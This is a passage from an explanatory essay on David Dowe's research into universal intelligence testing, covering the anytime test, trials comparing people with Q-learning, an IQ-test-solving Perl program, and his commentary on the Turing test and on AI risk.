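where the response time is the number of computing steps the program needs to reply to an action. A 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to reply counts as 30 bits. Only a fixed number of turns enter the calculation, which keeps it finite and makes environments that respond very slowly unlikely to appear in the test. The measure still depends on the universal computer, though the authors expect the choice to matter less as the number of environments and turns grows.

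The remaining problem was how hard the tasks should be. Computerised adaptive tests for humans already partly solved this by giving harder or easier questions depending on the answers so far. Their designers estimate a question's difficulty from earlier candidates' answers. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to calculate it in advance, so that the same scale could apply to a person, an ape and a program.

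### How the anytime test runs

The anytime intelligence test combines these changes. Its authors compare it to a random collection of video games, with short, easy games first and longer, harder ones for players who succeed. It starts with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond, then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an unused environment whose complexity is at most the current level and no more than 1 below it. If none remains, raise the level by 1 and try again.
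2. Let the subject act until the time runs out, and record its average reward, r.
3. Change the complexity level from ξ to ξ + ξr/2.
4. Increase the time limit by half.

The examiner can stop at any moment, and the score is the average of all the values of r.

A person can do nothing in a microsecond and scores zero at first. The time limit grows quickly, though, and the first 34 environments together take less than two seconds. The 44th lasts 37 seconds. Suppose the complexity level has reached 10 by then, and the person earns average rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 in the next three environments:

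| Environment | Time limit | Complexity level | Average reward | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44th | 37 seconds | 10 | 0.6 | 13 |
| 45th | 56 seconds | 13 | 0.2 | 14.3 |
| 46th | 84 seconds | 14.3 | −0.4 | 11.4 |

Tying the level to the size of the reward discourages cheating. If any failure lowered the level by a fixed amount, a subject could score 1 on an easy task, narrowly fail the next, and return to easy tasks with an average of about 0.5. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 moves the level from 10 to 15, and only a reward of about −0.67 brings it back to 10, for an average of about 0.17 over the two tasks.

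Averaging the scores this way works poorly when the subject is slow. If the person in the example scored zero in the first 43 environments, the overall score after 46 would be 0.4 ÷ 46, or less than 0.01. The test would have lasted just over four minutes by then. Ten more environments would extend it to about four hours, and the early zeros would still make up three-quarters of the results.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that slow subjects get many zeros, and they leave open how long a person or an ape would need for a good assessment. They also offer a version that limits turns instead of time. Comparing a subject's scores on the two versions could show whether it did badly because it was slow. An examiner who knows something about the subject could also start with a longer time limit, but subjects with different starting limits would not be taking quite the same test.

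### The 2011 trials

The work was part of anYnt (short for "Anytime Universal Intelligence"), a Spanish-funded project that ran from September 2009 to December 2011. According to anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the project's long-term aim was to let science measure the intelligence of apes, humans and machines in a universal and practical way. Besides Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, the team included Javier Insa-Cabrera and Sergio España-Cubillo in Valencia and María-Victoria Hernández-Lloreda in Madrid.

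The team tried simplified versions in which the subject moves between cells that form a small network. Two other agents, Good and Evil, leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. Each repeats a fixed sequence of moves, so a subject that works out Good's pattern can follow it. None of these trials used the adaptive procedure or measured the subject's speed.

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared four programs over 10,000 turns in a network of eight cells. A program that moved at random averaged about 0. One that stepped towards Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell reached about 0.5, and an "oracle" that knew Good's next move reached 0.83. The fourth program was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that uses past rewards to estimate the value of each action in each situation.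 It learned slowly but reached about 0.625.

The ranking was much the same over a larger set of environments. Q-learning did worse as complexity rose, while the other three programs, which follow fixed rules, barely changed. This is some evidence that the complexity measure reflects how hard an environment is for a program that has to learn.

In the more revealing trial, *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department in the same environments. Each person faced seven networks, ranging from three cells with 20 turns to nine cells with 80 turns. The screen showed coloured squares and neutral symbols, and people had to work out which symbol was Good. Q-learning was run on the same 20 sets of tasks.

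People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both tended to score lower as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. Within each network size, the correlation was significant for Q-learning at all seven sizes but for people at only two. The researchers suggest this may be because people carried experience from one task to the next, whereas Q-learning started from scratch each time.

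With only 20 people, the trial can't rule out a small human advantage. But a valid test of general intelligence should have put people far ahead of Q-learning, and this one didn't. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they also thought that the scores failed to represent the real difference and that the tests were probably not general enough.

That conclusion conflicts with the 2010 paper's claim that a general and formal test of intelligence would also define it. If the test defined intelligence, the researchers would have had to accept that Q-learning was as intelligent as the people. They rejected the result because they already had a separate idea of what intelligence is.

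They explained the result partly by the test's simplifications. Good and Evil never reacted to anything, and the measure of complexity was crude. The researchers had also tuned Q-learning for this kind of task by trying 400 combinations of settings, each in 1,000 practice sessions. They were not confident that a longer or harder test would favour people, who found some of the complex patterns very difficult. Q-learning needs many turns to learn, so extra time might increase its lead.

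The choice of environments may also have been a fault. Randomly generated worlds almost never contain other intelligent beings, yet human intelligence evolved among such beings. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had raised this problem in 2010, citing a study in which children and chimpanzees had similar skills with physical objects but children were better at social tasks. In 2011 the anYnt team proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution as a more realistic source of test environments. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) used the idea in experiments where learning algorithms cooperated and competed.

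Hernández-Orallo and Dowe noted in 2010 that an examiner could also evaluate a whole colony or swarm, whose members might each be very simple. Dowe later wrote about such groups in his papers with Chmait.

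## What has Dowe said about judging intelligent machines and about their dangers?

Dowe argues that winning at chess or quiz shows, or even passing a human IQ test, is weak evidence that a machine is intelligent. He wants tests that don't take humans as the standard. In a short article on the dangers of AI, written in December 2014, he shared Stephen Hawking's concerns and called for public discussion but proposed no technical or legal remedy.

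### A simple program that took IQ tests

Much of Dowe's case rests on the program that he and Pritika Sanghi presented in 2003. It had about 960 lines of Perl code. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe it as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

The program first searched each question for keywords. If it found "what" and "sequence", for example, it treated the question as a series and tried some standard patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same number each time. One series it could solve was 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19. Each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the next is 32. For word puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words. One puzzle gives "wi" and "nt" and asks for two letters that complete the first word and start the second. One answer is "re", which makes "wire" and "rent".

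The program could do little else, as it had no method for pictures, number grids, codes, directions or odd-one-out questions. When it could not attempt a five-option question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it a fifth of a mark, the average score from guessing. They also rewrote most of the questions by hand in a format it could read.

They tried it on twelve tests:

| Test | Program's score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
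| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The average was 96.27, close to the human average of 100, but it depends heavily on Eysenck's tests. The program averaged about 106 on those and about 78 on the other four. Sanghi and Dowe explained that the program did well on mathematics and patterns and badly on general knowledge and language. They had also written that a program should ideally not depend on one kind of test.

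The questions were prepared by hand and the score included marks for guessing, so the program didn't sit the tests as a person would. But Dowe's argument requires only that a program nobody would call intelligent can get an average score, and this one did on Eysenck's tests. Sanghi and Dowe thought IQ tests were easy to automate because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. A Turing test is much harder to prepare for because the judge can follow up on each reply.

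### The reply to Detterman

In February 2011, IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, responded with a challenge to the whole field of AI. He and other intelligence researchers would write a new set of tests and give a computer an IQ score. The challenge had an easier level, at which programmers could see the types of test in advance, and a harder one, which a computer had to pass to count as truly intelligent. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

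Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in the same journal that Sanghi and Dowe had in effect already done so. They agreed with Detterman that IQ tests were a better guide than chess or *Jeopardy!*, and more practical than the Turing test. They also conceded that Detterman's colleagues could easily write tests that the average person would pass and the Perl program would fail.

They objected that this would start a race, with the psychologists having to find new questions each time someone improved the program. The same thing happens with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, such as reading distorted letters. When programs learn to solve one kind, websites replace it with a harder kind. Questions chosen this way would separate people from the machines of that year, but would have no particular connection with intelligence.

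Another problem is that IQ tests depend on a population. Psychologists call a question hard if few people can answer it, and a score of 100 is the human average. Machines have no comparable population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine ridiculous. Anyone can write a program that fails the questions people find easy and answers the ones they find hard.

Human test results also don't predict which tasks will be hard for machines. Psychologists measure how closely performance on a task correlates with *g*, the general factor behind people's scores on many tests. The correlation is fairly weak for arithmetic and very strong for completing series, yet machines are good at arithmetic and can do well at completing series too. Reading distorted letters probably has little to do with *g*, but in 2012 it was still hard enough for machines that websites could use it to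 keep many of them out.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore preferred tests whose difficulty is calculated, such as the C-test. But they reported that the Perl program could score slightly better than people on the C-test, and they compared this result to a torpedo hitting their research plan. A better test would also need tasks too varied for a programmer to prepare for.

### Universal psychometrics

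In 2011, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo named the search for such tests "universal psychometrics" in *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?*, an article for general readers in The Conversation. They developed the idea with María-Victoria Hernández-Lloreda in a 2014 journal article, *Universal psychometrics*. The proposed field would use one set of measures for the cognitive abilities of people, animals, machines and groups. IQ tests would remain a good choice for people. Universal tests would be most useful when an examiner knows nothing about the subject, not even whether it is a human or a program.

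A test for such different subjects has to separate the task from the interface, which is how the subject receives the task and answers it. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) gave the example of Hawking, who had lost his speech and communicated slowly through a machine, so a conventional intelligence test would have severely underrated him. They also mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking.

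In their scheme, a universal test is a single task with any number of interfaces. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. An examiner who knew nothing about the test subject would look for its best result across different interfaces and speeds. Nobody could try every combination, so the test has to adapt to the subject as it runs.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. A high score is good evidence of ability, but a subject may score low either because it lacks the ability or because the examiner hasn't found the right interface. Allatt's case shows how serious it can be to mistake the lack of a suitable interface for a lack of ability.

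The 2011 article also argued briefly that a test for all machines would work for all animals. The argument relied on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple kind of computer, the Turing machine, can carry out any step-by-step calculation. But it also depends on the premise that an animal's behaviour results from such a calculation. Many scientists accept this premise, though the thesis doesn't establish it.

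Dowe returned to IQ tests in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (2017), a survey he wrote with Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and others of about thirty programs that had taken intelligence tests since the 1960s. They found that half of the programs had appeared since 2011 and that very few could handle more than one kind of test. They warned against the "big switch approach", in which a small program identifies the type of problem and hands it to a specialised method, as Sanghi and Dowe's program did.

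The survey recommended software that generates new questions of many kinds, including combinations of existing ones, so that programs could not memorise the answers. Its five authors acknowledged that they might disagree about how useful intelligence tests are for AI.

The Perl program's score was easy to dismiss because the program could do almost nothing else. When a current large language model does well on an IQ test, its score is harder to dismiss as a trick, because the model can also hold a conversation, write software and answer questions on most subjects.

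The point about populations still applies, however. People with an IQ of 120, roughly the top tenth of the population, have many abilities in common, but a model with the same score may lack some of them. Memorisation has also become a bigger problem, because developers train models on huge amounts of published text that may include the test questions and answers.

### The encyclopedia entry on the Turing test

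Dowe and the philosopher Graham Oppy wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Turing Test*, which first appeared in April 2003. In the current version, they defend the test against several common criticisms. One is that it is biased towards humans, since an intelligent creature might be unable to talk to us. They answer that Turing claimed only that a machine that passes probably has intelligence of our kind, and made no claim about creatures that fail.

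They also stress that the evidence comes in degrees. Succeeding in many long conversations with experts is much stronger evidence than fooling one inexperienced judge for five minutes, which shows little. They apply this to Eugene Goostman, a program that supposedly passed the test by fooling 33% of the judges at a 2014 competition. The trial was too small to show how the program would do against judges in general.

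The entry is more favourable to the Turing test than the 2012 paper, where Dowe and Hernández-Orallo called it a test of humanity rather than intelligence. The two positions are compatible, because passing could be good evidence of intelligence even if the test can't put people and machines on a common scale, as universal psychometrics requires.

Dowe and Hájek proposed a compression requirement that rules out a giant table of answers. But Oppy and Dowe think it is not obvious that Blockhead, an imaginary creature controlled by such a table, lacks intelligence, since it processes information.

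Oppy and Dowe judged that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was not close to passing, partly because it neither perceives nor acts. They left open whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 might lead to a system that could pass. OpenAI has since released both, along with more capable models, so their verdict on GPT-3 can't be used to judge current AI.

They also mention the fear that thinking machines might enslave or exterminate us. They point out that the fear is not an argument against the possibility of such machines. They say that assessing whether it is justified would be a major task, and they decline to do so.

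### The article on Hawking's warning

Dowe took up that fear under his own name in 2014. Hawking had told the BBC that AI, once developed, could redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and might end the human race. On 4 December, Dowe responded in The Conversation with *Is Stephen Hawking right? Could AI lead to the end of humankind?*

Dowe wrote that he shared the concerns of Hawking, Ray Solomonoff and others about faster and more intelligent machines. He also noted that many people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, saw benefits, and he left open who would turn out to be right.

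Solomonoff gave his warning in a 1967 research report, which Dowe quotes at length. Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but he thought the dangers were very serious. He wanted many people to work on the dangers in advance because he expected AI to arrive suddenly. Researchers might go from having no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine in about a month. Dowe called Solomonoff prescient for urging early thought about the problem, but did not say whether he also expected such a sudden change.

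Most of the article is about a more ordinary problem, the growing responsibility that people give to machines. Dowe's examples range from pocket calculators to air traffic control, guided missiles and driverless trucks. People delegate these jobs to save time and money or to improve accuracy. He states that hardware and software faults can be hard to detect yet do great damage in large systems, even without hackers or malicious intent.

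He is more tentative about what this could lead to. He can imagine computer systems going out of control without consciously taking over, and he suggests they might be so fast, and their components so small, that they would be "even hard to turn off". In one scenario, a computer transcribes speech badly, and a poor automatic translation makes the errors worse. The result slightly corrupts the instructions to another machine, with unpredictable consequences. He also mentions, without endorsing, the view that computer trading largely caused the 1987 stock market crash.

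Hawking feared machines that would surpass us, whereas Dowe's scenario requires only an undetected error and a system that people rely on too much. Accidents could plausibly happen this way, but Dowe doesn't explain how one could grow large enough to threaten humanity. His universal intelligence tests would not reveal this danger, because the machines involved might not be intelligent.

Dowe's one practical suggestion was that scriptwriters and AI researchers should work out possible scenarios together to encourage public discussion, which he thought was needed soon given the stakes. He gave no probabilities or dates, and no method for making systems safer or easier to shut down. He raised the legal and insurance problems of driverless vehicles but suggested no rules for them.

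In their 2012 paper, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote as if they expected machines to overtake people, saying that universal tests would become even more important "when machines get close to and ultimately beyond human intelligence". Dowe had also said that such tests could help drive AI development as well as track it, according to *Keeping tabs on Skynet* (2011), a Monash press release published by PhysOrg. Anyone who shares Hawking's concerns might see a conflict, since a test that speeds up AI would leave less time to prepare for it. Dowe's 2014 article does not discuss the tests.

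### Talks and media appearances

Dowe spoke at two Australian Singularity Summits, conferences named after the idea that machine intelligence will one day far exceed our own. Judging by their titles, his talks were about measuring intelligence rather than the dangers of intelligent machines. In August 2011 he spoke on information theory, compression and measures of intelligence, and a year later on Turing machines, Turing tests and intelligence. At the 2012 summit he also joined Marcus Hutter and J. Harland for a panel on Turing.

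He discussed the social effects of AI more directly on the radio. In September 2012 he was on an ABC Melbourne panel about AI and everyday life, with Adam Ford and Meredith Doig. Two days after the Hawking article appeared, he gave a seven-minute interview about it to the Queensland station 4BC.

In January 2015 Dowe joined Peter Corke on another ABC Melbourne programme to discuss whether robots would take people's jobs. His list of links mentioned on the programme includes Solomonoff's 1967 report, an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, and Frey and Osborne's 2013 study of which jobs computers might replace.

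In November 2015 Dowe was one of at least nine contributors, including Toby Walsh and Robert Sparrow, to a panel article in The Conversation that answered readers' questions about AI. He notes that his contributions were "subsequently substantially edited", so the published text is weaker evidence of his views than the article he wrote alone. The latest media item on his list is an August 2016 newspaper story about using AI in writing a film script, published years before chatbots based on large language models were widely used.
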